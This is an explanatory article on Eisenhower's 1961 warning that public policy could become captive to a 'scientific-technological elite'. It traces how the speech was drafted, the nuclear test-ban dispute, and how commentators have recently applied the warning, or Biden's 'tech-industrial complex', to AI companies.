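# Eisenhower's 1961 warning of a "scientific-technological elite" and its use about AI companies

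## What did Eisenhower warn of, and how was the speech written?

Dwight D. Eisenhower, the US President from 1953 to 1961 and a former commander of the Allied forces in Europe in the Second World War, gave his Farewell Address on radio and television on the evening of 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. The speech is famous for its warning about the "military-industrial complex", his term for the armed forces and the arms industry as a single interest that influences government. A few paragraphs later he also warned about scientific research, ending with the fear that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Historians have paid much less attention to this second warning. Commentators have recently revived it and now apply it to technology firms and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models.

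### The passage on research

In the *Farewell Address* (1961) Eisenhower said that new threats constantly arise and that he would "mention two only", beginning with the military. The country had no armaments industry until the Second World War, but now it had a permanent one. Three and a half million people worked in the defense establishment, and the government spent more each year on military security than the net income of all American corporations. Eisenhower thought this build-up necessary, but he asked his listeners to guard against the "unwarranted influence" that came with it, and he trusted "an alert and knowledgeable citizenry" to keep it within bounds.

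Eisenhower held the technological revolution of recent decades "largely responsible" for the changes in the military and industry. Research had become central to this revolution, he argued, and also more formal, complex and expensive, so the federal government paid for or directed a steadily growing share of it. Task forces of scientists in laboratories and testing fields had overshadowed the solitary inventor "tinkering in his shop". Universities had changed in the same way, and there, partly because of the huge costs, "a government contract becomes virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". He warned that federal jobs, the allocation of projects and "the power of money" might come to dominate scholars.

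Eisenhower then turned to the reverse problem. The nation should respect science, he said, but it must also watch for "the equal and opposite danger" of a public policy captive to the elite. The first danger was that scholars would lose their independence to the government that funds them, and the second was that officials who answer to voters would lose theirs to the experts whose knowledge they need. Both can grow out of the same arrangement, because a government that pays for most research and needs the results to make decisions comes to depend on the people it pays. Quoting only the warning about experts leaves out his equal concern for protecting scholars from the state that funds them.

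Eisenhower said the task of statesmanship was "to mold, to balance, and to integrate" these and other forces within a democratic system. Balance was a theme of the entire speech, and *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address*, a chapter in the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, treats it as the key to his presidency. In an earlier part of the speech that few people now remember, he warned of the temptation in any crisis to believe that "some spectacular and costly action" would solve everything. His examples included a huge increase in new weapons and "a dramatic expansion in basic and applied research", so he had already presented research as something a frightened country might spend too much on.

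Eisenhower used "captive" in its ordinary sense of being held and unable to act freely. Readers today may associate the word with the theory of regulatory capture, in which a public body serves the industry it ought to govern. Economists developed that theory mostly after the speech, and Eisenhower mentioned neither a regulator nor a regulated firm in this passage.

### Sputnik, the missile gap and the President's scientists

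On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It was the size of a beach ball and weighed 84 kilograms. Rigden (2007) recounts in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that people in Washington worried about the rocket that launched it, because a rocket that could lift such a load could also carry a weapon to Western Europe and perhaps beyond. The labor leader Walter Reuther called the launch "a bloodless Pearl Harbor". Two months later the United States tried to launch a two-kilogram satellite, but the rocket exploded on the pad.

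In between, Eisenhower received the Gaither report from a committee he had appointed, led by H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation. The committee concluded that his thrift with the defense budget put the country at grave risk, according to American Heritage's *Eisenhower's Farewell*. Democrats in Congress took up the charge as the "missile gap", the claim that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy made it a major issue in the 1960 election. The claim was wrong. Photographs from U-2 spy planes had shown Eisenhower that the Soviets had deployed very few such missiles, but he could not publish the proof without revealing how he got it. On 7 February 1961, three weeks after the Farewell Address, the New York Times reported on its front page that Kennedy's own defense study had found no evidence of a gap.

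The scare after Sputnik had already led Eisenhower to approve a larger defense budget than he believed necessary. But when Congress tried in 1959 to appropriate $137 million for Nike Zeus, an antimissile missile of doubtful effectiveness, he insisted on completing tests first. The lead contractor and eight subcontractors then bought full-page newspaper advertisements showing where in the country the contract money would go. According to American Heritage, members of Congress from those areas began making speeches about Soviet superiority.

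The same crisis brought scientists into the White House. A Science Advisory Committee had existed since 1951, but President Truman never asked it for advice, and its members had come close to resigning together. Eisenhower met them on 15 October 1957, eleven days after Sputnik. The chairman was the physicist I. I. Rabi, a friend from Eisenhower's time as president of Columbia University. According to Rigden, who follows the minutes, Eisenhower asked whether the Soviets were outdistancing American science. Rabi answered that the Americans still had some advantages but that the Soviets could quickly overtake them. He said that many of the policy questions that reached the President had a strong scientific component, and urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a committee to support the adviser, and Eisenhower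 agreed to both the adviser and the committee.

Killian took the post on 7 November. According to the Eisenhower Library, Eisenhower moved the old committee into the White House on 21 November, enlarged it and renamed it the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). This gave the committee direct access to him. Rigden, a physicist, thinks scientists have arguably never had a firmer influence on national policy. That verdict is generous, but the change from Truman's day was clearly large. The chemist George Kistiakowsky, who succeeded Killian as adviser in July 1959, later explained that a president under pressure from the armed services would turn to scientists because they "seemed less tainted by particular interests and constituencies". Eisenhower warned the country about policy becoming captive to experts three years after he gave scientists this access.

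The best contemporary figures on the scale of the state's role come from an analysis that Jack Raymond of the New York Times published two days after Eisenhower left office. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* summarizes it. National security took 59 percent of a federal budget of $80.9 billion, or about $48 billion. The federal government supported more than 60 percent of the nation's scientific research, so Eisenhower's second warning described a country in which most research already depended on federal money. Raymond also counted 726 former high-ranking officers on the payrolls of the 100 leading defense contractors. A 1960 congressional report had put the number at about 1,400, probably because it included every retired officer above the rank of major.

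### The drafters and their drafts

In his last years as President, Eisenhower had three speechwriters, led by Malcolm Moos, a political scientist from Johns Hopkins University. Ralph Williams, a naval officer, handled the passages on national security, and Stephen Hess, a former student of Moos, wrote mainly on party politics. On 20 May 1959, Moos noted for the file that the President had mentioned "one speech he would like very much to make", a ten-minute farewell to Congress and the American people. Hess, who quotes the note in *Eisenhower's farewell addresses*, names Moos and Williams as the main writers of the eventual speech, with "massive additions and corrections" from the President's brother Milton. He describes his own part as some early kibitzing.

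At first the speech had hardly any content. That month Eisenhower wrote to Milton that he wanted to say nothing partisan and to emphasize "a few homely truths". *In Archive, New Light on Evolution of Eisenhower Speech* (New York Times, 2010) reports that in April 1960 an aide pointed the speechwriters to George Washington's 1796 farewell address and its warning against "overgrown military establishments". Williams wrote the decisive memo on 31 October 1960, after a talk with Moos, but it was about a different speech, the 1961 State of the Union message. He wrote that the United States had for the first time "a permanent war-based industry", that generals and admirals retired early into jobs there, and that the "merchants of death" must not come to dictate national policy. Moos asked him to develop the idea.

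Accounts differ on when Eisenhower first saw a draft. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* says Moos gave it to him in November, Schlesinger, in *Drafting History*, says early December, and American Heritage says shortly before Christmas. Moos recalled that the President liked it. American Heritage also gives some credit to Norman Cousins, the editor of the Saturday Review, who telephoned on 14 December to urge a farewell address. Cousins may have sped up the work, but the plan for an address was by then a year and a half old.

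Milton Eisenhower, who was president of Johns Hopkins, began revising the text at the end of December. On the 30th he dictated a new opening to the President's secretary and covered her typescript with handwritten comments. The new opening turned the speech, which the writers had meant for Congress, into a television address to the public. Milton also added the reference to an alert citizenry that could keep the military and industry in their proper place, which made the threat sound manageable for a healthy democracy. In a later draft Moos softened the text again by adding "whether sought or unsought" to the warning against unwarranted influence, so that nobody would take it as a charge of deliberate subversion. The President met Milton and Moos together on 6 and 10 January and Milton alone on the 13th, and the last draft is dated 16 January.

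Historians could not trace much of this drafting until 2010, when Moos's son Grant cleared out a family cabin in Minnesota and found the speechwriter's papers, which included 21 previously unknown drafts. The Eisenhower Library's guide, *Farewell Address*, lists these alongside eight drafts that the Library already held, dated 6 to 16 January 1961. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* counts only seven drafts at the Library and observes that they show a nearly finished speech. That is true of the January drafts, but most of the shaping took place earlier, in the drafts from the cabin.

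The cabin papers also contradict the accepted history of the phrase "military-industrial complex". Williams recalled in later life that the complex began as "war-based" and became "military" in subsequent drafts. But "military" is already in the first draft from the cabin, and Valoise Armstrong, the archivist who processed the papers, told the Los Angeles Times, in *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address*, that "military-industrial complex" was "in there all along". Williams did write "war-based industrial complex" in the memo of 31 October, before any known draft of the address. He seems to have remembered the order of the two words correctly but not when one replaced the other. HistoryNet similarly says that the staff discussed a "war based" complex and that the exact phrase first appeared in a full draft that autumn.

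### Who wrote the passage on research?

There is much less evidence about the origin of the second warning. Williams's memo is an unlikely source. The Eisenhower Foundation's summary of the *Memorandum Proposing Themes for President Eisenhower's 1961 State of the Union Address* lists militarism, political violence around the world, and a review of the President's earlier speeches for consistency, but not research. According to news reports on the cabin papers, the speech began as a reflection on public service and the role of the military and only later expanded to cover the technological revolution, so the warning was probably not part of the original plan.

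The draft of 7 January 1961 already contained both the worry about federal research money and the phrase "scientific-technological elite", according to the Eisenhower Foundation's description, *Draft of Eisenhower's Farewell Address Warning Against the Military-Industrial Complex*. The first drafts are undated but come from around November, so the passage was written within a period of about two months. The Eisenhower Library's finding aid *Larson, Arthur and Malcolm C. Moos* (2010) lists one draft from 16 December, three from 21 December, two from 29 December and three from 30 December. It notes that one of the 30 December drafts carries Milton Eisenhower's edits, but otherwise gives only dates and folder numbers, so it cannot show whether the passage was there on 21 December or came in with Milton's rewriting nine days later.

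The handwriting on the drafts does not settle who contributed what, either. The Eisenhower Library attributes the edits on the 7 January draft to Milton, while the Foundation identifies the handwriting on the same pages as the President's. Schlesinger says the President struck out the word "jealously" before "guard", but HistoryNet says Milton did. The opening is also credited to two people, since Le Tellier (2010), relaying the work of the writer Jim Newton, says the President rewrote it himself. The Library is the better authority on the handwriting because it keeps the document. But even a secure identification would not show whose idea a passage was. Milton said that his brother's phrases were no different from his own, and the historian David Nichols told Milburn, for *New Revelations Into Ike's Farewell Address* (2010), that the brothers' conversations were off the record.

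There is circumstantial evidence that Moos supplied the idea behind the passage. In a 1972 interview he named three things that had drawn him to Williams's idea: the many advertisements in aerospace journals, a former student's study of retired officers in the defense industry, and his own knowledge, as an academic, of what defense money did to university research. The third closely matches the first half of the passage. But Milton ran a research university, and Eisenhower had run one too. Harold Stassen, who served in the administration, remembered the President warning the military chiefs as early as December 1954 about soldiers and industrialists "parceling out the contracts for weapons and research". The idea could therefore have come from Moos, Milton or Eisenhower himself.

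Schlesinger reports that Moos's early draft spoke of a "military-industrial-scientific complex" and that the President's science adviser talked him out of the word "scientific". If so, the first warning originally included scientists, which would link it to the second. American Heritage tells the same story and names the adviser as Killian, but Killian had handed that post to Kistiakowsky in July 1959, although he still sat with PSAC in December 1960. Neither account identifies a particular draft, and Armstrong's finding that the phrase "military-industrial complex" was there from the start counts against the story. Schlesinger also reports that a later version said "military-industrial-congressional complex", but *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* found no record of that phrase in the surviving drafts.

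It is therefore still unknown who wrote the second warning, and the date it was added to the speech is known only to within about two months. There is much less doubt that Eisenhower stood behind the words. He edited his major speeches draft after draft, and Williams, who had no reason to play down the writers' part, said in 1988 that Eisenhower "was not a man to let anybody put words in his mouth".

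## Whom did Eisenhower mean by a "scientific-technological elite"?

Eisenhower never defined the phrase. He came closest at his last press conference, the morning after the speech, when a reporter asked him about it. Several of his science advisers wrote about whom they thought he had meant, but only long afterward. Historians have searched the records of his presidency for a case that fits the warning, and the most detailed one they have offered is the dispute over banning nuclear tests.

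### The answer at the press conference

On 18 January 1961 Lillian Levy of Science Service, an agency that supplied newspapers with science news, asked Eisenhower what specific steps he would recommend to prevent the danger he had described. According to the transcript, *The President's News Conference* (1961), he knew of nothing "possible, or useful, except the performance of the duties of responsible citizenship". He said that only "an alert and informed citizenry" could prevent such abuses, some of which could come about "unwittingly".

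Eisenhower then said that almost every magazine, whatever it was advertising, carried a picture of the Titan or Atlas missile or of solid fuel. He called this "almost an insidious penetration of our own minds" by the idea that the country was engaged only in weaponry and missiles. He said the country had these weapons to protect values deeper than life or property.

Levy had asked about experts, but Eisenhower answered about the arms business. He proposed the same remedy he had offered the night before against the military-industrial complex, and his word "unwittingly" echoes "whether sought or unsought" from the same passage. He was speaking off the cuff, so he may have slipped back to his first warning. Or he may never have sharply separated the two warnings, and thought of the elite as the technical side of the missile business. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* leans toward the second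 explanation and finds the influence of aerospace advertisements "easy to see" in the line about the elite. The chapter also quotes Killian, who often saw articles and advertisements in the aerospace and electronics press anger the President. Killian remembered him saying, "We must avoid letting the munitions companies dictate the pattern of our organization."

That remark is about companies, and a magazine picture of a missile is a poor example of an expert capturing public policy, so we cannot identify the elite from the press conference. But Eisenhower's answer makes it less likely that he was thinking mainly of university scientists or his own advisers, because he talked about missiles when a science reporter invited him to talk about scientists.

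Eisenhower's remedy, an alert citizenry, was also weaker than it sounded. He had withheld the photographs that disproved the missile gap, so even alert citizens could not check what the experts claimed.

### What his science advisers remembered

Herbert York, a nuclear physicist, gave the fullest explanation of whom Eisenhower meant. York said Eisenhower had in mind one part of the elite, the "hard-sell technologists" who tried to exploit Sputnik and the missile gap. York had been the first director of the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and after Sputnik he joined the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) and then became the Pentagon's first Director of Defense Research and Engineering. He gave a speech about the second warning when he accepted an award in April 1976, and *Physics Today* printed a shortened version, "Eisenhower's other warning," in January 1977.

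York also explained how these people gained their influence. Scientists came out of the war with enormous prestige. People believed that radar had saved Britain and the atomic bomb had ended the war, and antibiotics had recently begun to save their children. So much of the public saw scientists as magicians with a private source of wisdom, and many scientists agreed. They thought that only they understood the Soviet threat and that they had a patriotic duty to save everyone else from it, "whether we wanted them to or not".

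They needed very little evidence for their claims about the Soviet Union. They worked out what the Soviets ought to do next, assumed that the Soviets were rational, and concluded that they must already be doing it. Then they proposed a weapon to meet the danger. By this logic, any device that an American engineer could imagine might be treated as a Soviet threat that the United States had to answer. York thought most of the proposals were costly, complicated, and "loaded with more engineering virtuosity than good sense". Anyone who hesitated was accused of being out of touch, technically backward, or willing to put the budget ahead of survival.

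A document from the time supports part of this account. In May 1959 the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) (1959) drew up a secret list of its main actions since November 1957. One of its panels had reported that nobody could build a nuclear-powered aircraft that met the Air Force's requirements with the technology of the day. Another had studied defenses against ballistic missiles and stressed how difficult and uncertain they were. It thought that until 1965 the country could protect itself more surely and cheaply by dispersing, hardening and hiding its forces. Nuclear-powered aircraft and missile defenses were the kind of proposals York described, and PSAC's scientists were among those who told the President what was wrong with them.

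However, the line between salesmen and sound engineers was less clear than York's phrase suggests. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, York called Wernher von Braun, a German-born rocket engineer then working for the US Army, and his superiors "good publicists". In December 1957, York led a three-man PSAC panel that compared von Braun's rocket with the Navy's Vanguard. The panel gave von Braun's rocket an even chance of working the first time, and Vanguard an even chance of ever working. It recommended von Braun's, which put the first American satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958. Only other rocket experts could have told the President that the better publicist also had the better rocket.

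York stated as a fact whom Eisenhower had in mind, but he reported no conversation in which the President told him. He wrote that his own views and Eisenhower's warnings "both arose out of the same set of circumstances". York is therefore a good witness to what Eisenhower faced in those years, but he was inferring what Eisenhower meant.

Killian visited Eisenhower at Walter Reed Hospital a few months before the former president died in March 1969. In Rigden's retelling of Killian's 1977 memoir, Eisenhower asked after "my scientists" and mentioned several by name. He said they were one of the few groups he had met in Washington who seemed "there to help the country and not to help themselves". If Killian remembered this correctly, Eisenhower did not count PSAC among the people he had warned about. The remark also suggests that he judged experts by whether they had something to gain, which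 fits his complaints about missile advertising.

Jerome Wiesner, who joined PSAC in 1958, linked the warning to Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), and the physicist Edward Teller. In *President Eisenhower's Changing Search for Peace*, an essay on the MIT Media Lab's website, he recalled that the two men had pressed Eisenhower to resume nuclear tests. Wiesner wrote that Eisenhower gave way and was troubled enough by it to issue his farewell warning. But Wiesner's memory was unreliable. He thought that Eisenhower had warned of a "Military-Industrial-Educational Complex", and he dated the loss of a U-2 over the Soviet Union to 1959, a year too early.

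All three men served on the same committee, and York and Killian published their accounts some sixteen years after the speech. They had an obvious interest in showing that the President had been warning about somebody else, so their agreement is weaker evidence than that of three independent witnesses. They are more believable because Eisenhower's answer to Levy, which was on the record long before any of them wrote, supports their accounts. Eisenhower most likely meant people who used technical authority to promote weapons, whether they worked in industry, the laboratories or the government.

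But Eisenhower's wording was broader than that, and he made no exceptions. York himself extended the warning to people who said in the 1970s that only nuclear experts were fit to decide where to build power stations. Others have applied it to York's own side. *The Military Industrial Complex*, a column on the website of the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly, uses the phrase for scientists who favored arms control.

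### The nuclear test ban

The historian Benjamin Greene has made the most detailed case that a scientific elite captured one of Eisenhower's policies. *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite* (Greene 2015) argues that a group inside the administration monopolized the technical conclusions about nuclear testing, and so held the President back during the first half of his presidency from seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union. The article builds on Greene's 2006 book, *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*. His argument is about who fits the phrase, whether or not Eisenhower had these people in mind when he used it.

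Strauss, a financier with no scientific training, was at the center of the group. His power came from his position and his influence over which scientists the President heard. Snead (2008), in *Review of Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, reports Greene's finding that before 1957 Strauss kept almost every dissenting opinion from reaching Eisenhower. York (2007), in *Lecture by Herbert F. York*, a 2005 talk, similarly recalled that Eisenhower's first-term advisers on the subject all came from the nuclear world, and that Strauss had essentially promoted them.

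Secrecy made this control much easier, because anyone who wanted to dispute the AEC's technical claims needed access to secret data, and the AEC could take that access away. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, had advised against developing the hydrogen bomb and had become a personal enemy of Strauss. In 1954 the AEC revoked his security clearance after hearings. York explained that Strauss wanted to do more than drop Oppenheimer as an adviser because other parts of the government could still have consulted him if he had kept his clearance.

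Eisenhower still had doubts about testing. In mid-1955 he asked Strauss why the country needed more bombs. That June he met Strauss, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, and heard only opposition to a ban. Teller told him that stopping the tests would be "a crime against humanity". In October 1956, sixteen days before the presidential election, the White House gave the Sunday newspapers a statement on nuclear testing that a number of scientists had endorsed. Even this endorsement from outside scientists reached the President through Strauss, the head of the AEC, who called them a "distinguished and representative group" in *Memorandum for the President* (Strauss, 1956).

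The clearest example of how the group worked comes from the spring of 1957. Eisenhower had said publicly that he thought a move toward a test ban was now possible. According to York, Senator Henry Jackson, who strongly opposed a ban, then arranged for Lawrence, Teller and a third physicist, Mark Mills, to brief the President. They told him that they were close to developing a "clean bomb", a large weapon with much less radioactive fallout, but needed more tests to finish it. They also said that underground testing would solve the fallout problem, but that they were only just learning how to do it. They had turned fallout, the main objection to testing, into an argument for more tests. A president without other nuclear physicists to consult could hardly judge whether the promise was realistic. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that a ban was a good idea in the long run, but perhaps not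 yet.

York thought the briefing stopped Eisenhower for only a few months, because after Sputnik the President had PSAC to advise him. Its members included the physicists Rabi and Hans Bethe, who knew as much about nuclear weapons as Strauss's scientists did. In January 1958 a PSAC panel under Caryl Haskins told the National Security Council, the President's main forum for defense and foreign policy, that the government needed to know how much the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose if all tests stopped, and whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating.

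Eisenhower ordered the study, and Bethe led it. Bethe's working group included representatives of the AEC, the Defense Department and the CIA as well as PSAC, so opponents of a ban took part. Rigden's list of the study's questions differs slightly, replacing the one about Soviet losses with one about a ban's effect on the American weapons laboratories, but the committee's own list from 1959 is the better source. The group delivered its report on 28 March 1958 and made no recommendation.

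PSAC then met for three days in April at an Air Force base in Puerto Rico to discuss the findings. It concluded that a halt would leave the United States technically ahead for at least several years, and that the country could not keep this lead in any other way. It therefore wanted a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after the Hardtack tests, which the United States was to carry out that year. According to Rigden, the members endorsed a halt in principle with one dissenting vote. By arguing from military advantage, they answered Strauss and Teller on national security, where the two had seemed strongest.

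Historians disagree about how quickly the new advice took effect. Rigden thinks that by early 1958 PSAC already had more influence on Eisenhower than Strauss did. Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York* notes that when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered a moratorium in March, Eisenhower reluctantly followed the advice of Strauss, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and the weapon designers. He did not accept until seven months and two test series later. But PSAC had also advised waiting until after Hardtack, and much of the delay therefore fits its advice too.

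Public fear of fallout, at home and abroad, put increasing pressure on Eisenhower to stop the tests. But protesters could not answer claims about clean bombs and Soviet cheating that rested on secret information. Eisenhower needed a second group of scientists with security clearances and direct access to him to answer those claims. He already had such a group in the White House, and it proved to be the remedy that worked, but he did not mention it when Levy asked him for specific steps.

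### Was Eisenhower really captive?

The second group of scientists had political aims too. In *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, Bridger (2011) writes that Bethe and Rabi used their new positions to push Eisenhower toward a test ban and a more moderate nuclear strategy. Their views were well known. In 1949 both had opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Rabi had signed a statement calling it "necessarily an evil thing". York recalled that Lawrence and Teller were furious about that advice because they thought the advisers had let their moral views color their technical judgment. Someone could have made the same complaint in 1958, when PSAC drew a recommendation from a report that contained none.

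*Eisenhower's Scientists*, a paper in the journal Foreign Policy Analysis, treats the episode as a contest between rival experts. On this view, scientists have the most influence when an issue is complex and uncertain and politicians depend on their advice. Rivals without access wait for an opening, attack the credibility of the current advisers and then replace them. Sputnik gave PSAC such an opening. Eisenhower depended on scientists as much after 1957 as before, but he now benefited from hearing them disagree.

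The new advisers were also wrong about an important matter, the detection of secret underground tests, and here the "hard-sell" side had found a real weakness. In the summer of 1958, PSAC's James Fisk led the American delegation at a conference of experts in Geneva on how to detect secret tests. Seismic data from the Hardtack II series soon showed that the conference's conclusions about underground explosions needed substantial revision, and PSAC issued a public statement on the problem in January 1959. Teller kept inventing ways the Soviets might cheat. PSAC's panels found that hiding large tests would be very costly, but that did not rule it out.

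Snead concludes from Greene's book that the lack of any scientific consensus kept Eisenhower from forming a coherent negotiating strategy. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 as a partial success that then failed. York blamed mutual distrust for the collapse, and Rigden stresses the U-2 affair of May 1960, which drew attention away from the talks. Kennedy's government agreed a treaty in 1963 that avoided the problem of detection by leaving out underground tests.

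Reviewers accepted much of Greene's account, but some had reservations about what followed from it. The reviewer for The Journal of Military History thought he had shown thoroughly that Eisenhower personally wanted a ban. The reviewer for Technology and Culture, in an extract on the bookseller Powell's website, admired the book but called its conclusions "bound to be controversial", partly because of what they implied about Eisenhower's control over his own administration. The reviewer for Parameters, quoted by the bookseller Fishpond, said only that the period "may, or may not" have been an important missed opportunity for a total ban.

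The first of these reservations is the more serious for the idea of capture. If Strauss could decide what the President knew, Eisenhower was a weaker leader than many historians now believe. *Eisenhower and the Farewell Address* rejects the general idea that his advisers "hemmed in" the President. Greene also treats Eisenhower as having some freedom to act. He praises him for eventually overruling the opponents of a ban, but criticizes him for not leading decisively enough to change the outcome. Strauss's group seems to have delayed Eisenhower's policy by controlling what he heard, but Eisenhower could have looked for other advice sooner.

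Eisenhower did not blame scientists for the failure. At the press conference where Levy asked her question, he said he was disappointed that real disarmament was no closer. When another reporter asked about the greatest problem facing his successor, he named the "intransigent, unreasonable attitude of the Communist bloc".

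## How is the warning quoted about AI companies?

People who cite Eisenhower in arguments about AI usually mean his first warning, about the "military-industrial complex". They change a word or two of that phrase and ignore the passage on research. Those who quote the line about a "scientific-technological elite" have mostly been American conservatives, who have used it against arms controllers, climate scientists and public health officials. Very few named writers have applied it to AI companies.

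### Biden's "tech-industrial complex"

In his farewell address on 15 January 2025, two days before the sixty-fourth anniversary of Eisenhower's, President Joe Biden warned that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America" and that a few very rich people held a dangerous amount of power. He recalled Eisenhower's military-industrial complex, quoted half a sentence about it ("The potential for the disastrous rise of misplaced power"), and said he was equally concerned about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". The New York Times' *Full Transcript of President Biden’s Farewell Address* (2025) contains no other quotation from Eisenhower, and CBS News' *In final address, Biden warns of rise of "tech industrial complex"* reports the same words. Biden left out the passage on research, which is the part of Eisenhower's speech about technology and starts only a few sentences after the line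 he quoted.

Biden's first examples were misinformation, a crumbling free press, and social networks giving up fact-checking. He then turned to AI, which he called the most consequential technology of our time. He hoped it would help end cancer, but feared that without safeguards it would threaten rights, privacy and the way people work. He named no AI company and did not say that any had distorted a particular policy.

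Eisenhower's "military-industrial complex" included the military, which is part of the government, but Biden's "tech-industrial complex" refers only to private business. Biden also called for higher taxes on billionaires, an end to hidden campaign money, and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress. These are measures against rich people buying influence, and they owe more to the late nineteenth-century campaigns against the robber barons, which Biden also praised, than to either of Eisenhower's warnings. Like Eisenhower, though, Biden warned about an industry he wanted the country to have. Eisenhower thought the arms build-up necessary, and Biden said that America, "not China", must lead the world in developing AI.

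In *Silicon Sovereigns*, the law scholar Chesterman (2025) uses Biden's phrase as a heading and applies it to AI companies. He describes Eisenhower as concerned about the arms industry's influence on procurement and defense policy, and does not mention the scientific-technological elite. He argues that users would like to restrain AI companies but lack the leverage, and that the companies, which do have it, don't want to limit their own profits. He concludes that a technology company too big to regulate is too big. He comes closest to the warning about the elite when he remarks that corporate lawyers have "hopelessly outgunned" the government's, which at least concerns who has the expertise.

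Others have also drawn on Eisenhower's warning about the military-industrial complex rather than the one about a scientific-technological elite. Fair Observer's *NATO’s Logic, AI’s Logic* (2026), which grew out of its author's conversation with an AI model, compares Silicon Valley's ambition to build human-level AI with the military-industrial complex. In *The techno-military-industrial-academic complex*, the AI ethicist Wallach (2022) criticized Yale, where he was an affiliated scholar, for accepting $15.3 million from Eric Schmidt, the former chairman of Google, for a program on AI, emerging technologies and "national power". Wallach had taken part in the Harvard strike of 1969, when students accused the university of complicity in the Vietnam War, and he saw the gift as a new version of the old problem. He wrote that technology firms readily fund research that serves their interests while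 the humanities struggle for money, and that "university capture by the tech industry is nearing completion". Eisenhower's passage on research, which warned about money dominating scholars in almost the same terms, would have suited this complaint much better, but Wallach cited only the military-industrial complex.

### The elite line and Silicon Valley

The clearest use of the second warning against technology companies is TechRadar's *Quote of the day by US President Dwight D Eisenhower*, a short opinion column by the journalist Keumars Afifi-Sabet, published on 7 August 2026 in a series on famous quotations. The headline contains only the clause about public policy becoming captive and the claim that it foreshadowed "Silicon Valley's global domination", but the column also quotes the sentence on government money. Afifi-Sabet thinks the warning has largely come true, first with the companies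 of the early internet and now with AI.

His summary is partly accurate. He explains that Eisenhower feared the pursuit of government contracts would crowd out curiosity, and that a scientific and technological elite might overwhelm elected officials. But he also has Eisenhower predicting that people would pursue projects in the name of progress regardless of the consequences for society, and that prediction does not appear in the passage on research. His evidence of capture is corporate lobbying and the seats that the Trump administration has given to business interests. Any rich industry can lobby, so to show that an elite of experts had captured policy, he would have needed a case in which officials gave way because they could not judge a technical claim themselves. The government contracts in his quotation also carry money from the state to researchers, whereas his lobbying figures concern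 money that companies spend to influence the state.

No prominent politician, scholar or critic of AI seems to have applied Eisenhower's phrase "scientific-technological elite" to AI companies, which is surprising because it seems to fit them well. One likely reason is that "military-industrial complex" is much better known, so audiences will recognize it even if a speaker changes one word. The warning about the elite also had an established political use by the time AI companies became powerful, and people on the left who distrust those companies may avoid it because they associate it with attacks on climate science or vaccines.

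Austin Sarat, a professor of political science and law at Amherst College, comes closer to the second warning in substance, without quoting it, in *At G7 Meeting, AI Titans Showed Themselves to Be the World’s New “Power Elite”* (The Fulcrum, 2026). The essay is about a working lunch on AI that the leaders of seven large democracies held with the heads of technology companies on 17 June 2026, during the G7 summit at Evian-les-Bains in France. Sarat stresses that the lunch was part of the main agenda and that the executives sat at the same table as presidents and prime ministers. Drawing on reports by Axios, he writes that the executives asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing AI, and for a coalition led by the United States to write global rules.

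Sarat took his phrase from *The Power Elite*, sociologist C. Wright Mills's 1956 book, which argued that corporate, military and political leaders together controlled the American government. Sarat thought Mills would have been surprised only by how openly they now did so. He also compared the Trump administration's talk of a race with China to the alarm after Sputnik, when fear of falling behind sped up American weapons programs. The comparison fits the evidence from Eisenhower's presidency well, since his former adviser York described technologists who used that fear to sell their projects.

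Mills's elite, however, holds power because of the positions its members occupy, while Eisenhower's holds it because officials depend on what its members know. This difference affects the remedy. Sarat follows Mills in hoping for an alliance of intellectual critics and popular movements, but in the dispute over nuclear tests only rival scientists could answer the secret technical claims. The forum that the executives proposed would provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", in the words Axios quoted. It could do some of what PSAC did for Eisenhower if it were independent of the companies, but it would be a fair example of what he warned about if they supplied its experts.

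### Other experts, other causes

In the mid-1970s the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that the left quoted Eisenhower's first warning out of context, and offered the second as a correction. She said the elite were mainly people who attended the Pugwash Conferences, meetings begun in 1957 at which American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear weapons. She believed they wanted the United States to disarm, had moved into government as soon as Eisenhower left, and had stopped the country from building a second thousand Minuteman missiles and a new bomber.

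Schlafly's targets were scientists who influenced policy, so Eisenhower's phrase can be applied loosely to them. But her reading is a very weak account of what he meant. The decisions she objected to came after the speech, and in the speech he called disarmament "a continuing imperative" and admitted to "a definite sense of disappointment" that he had not achieved more. York, who was in a better position to know, thought the warning was about people selling weapons, which is nearly the opposite of her reading.

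Later writers applied the warning to more targets. First Things' *What Do Stem Cell Debates, Global Warming Hysteria, and Obesity War Have in Common?* says that all three threaten to empower Eisenhower's elite. Pavlos Papadopoulos, who teaches humanities at Wyoming Catholic College, wrote in The American Conservative's *Eisenhower’s Farewell Address at 60* that the response to COVID-19 had shown a public life "enchanted" by experts. In January 2022 Florida Governor Ron DeSantis told a conservative gala in Palm Beach that Eisenhower had warned of policy being "hijacked by a scientific and technological elite", Florida Politics reported. He added that a statesman's job was to keep policy from "people like Anthony Fauci", the President's chief medical adviser.

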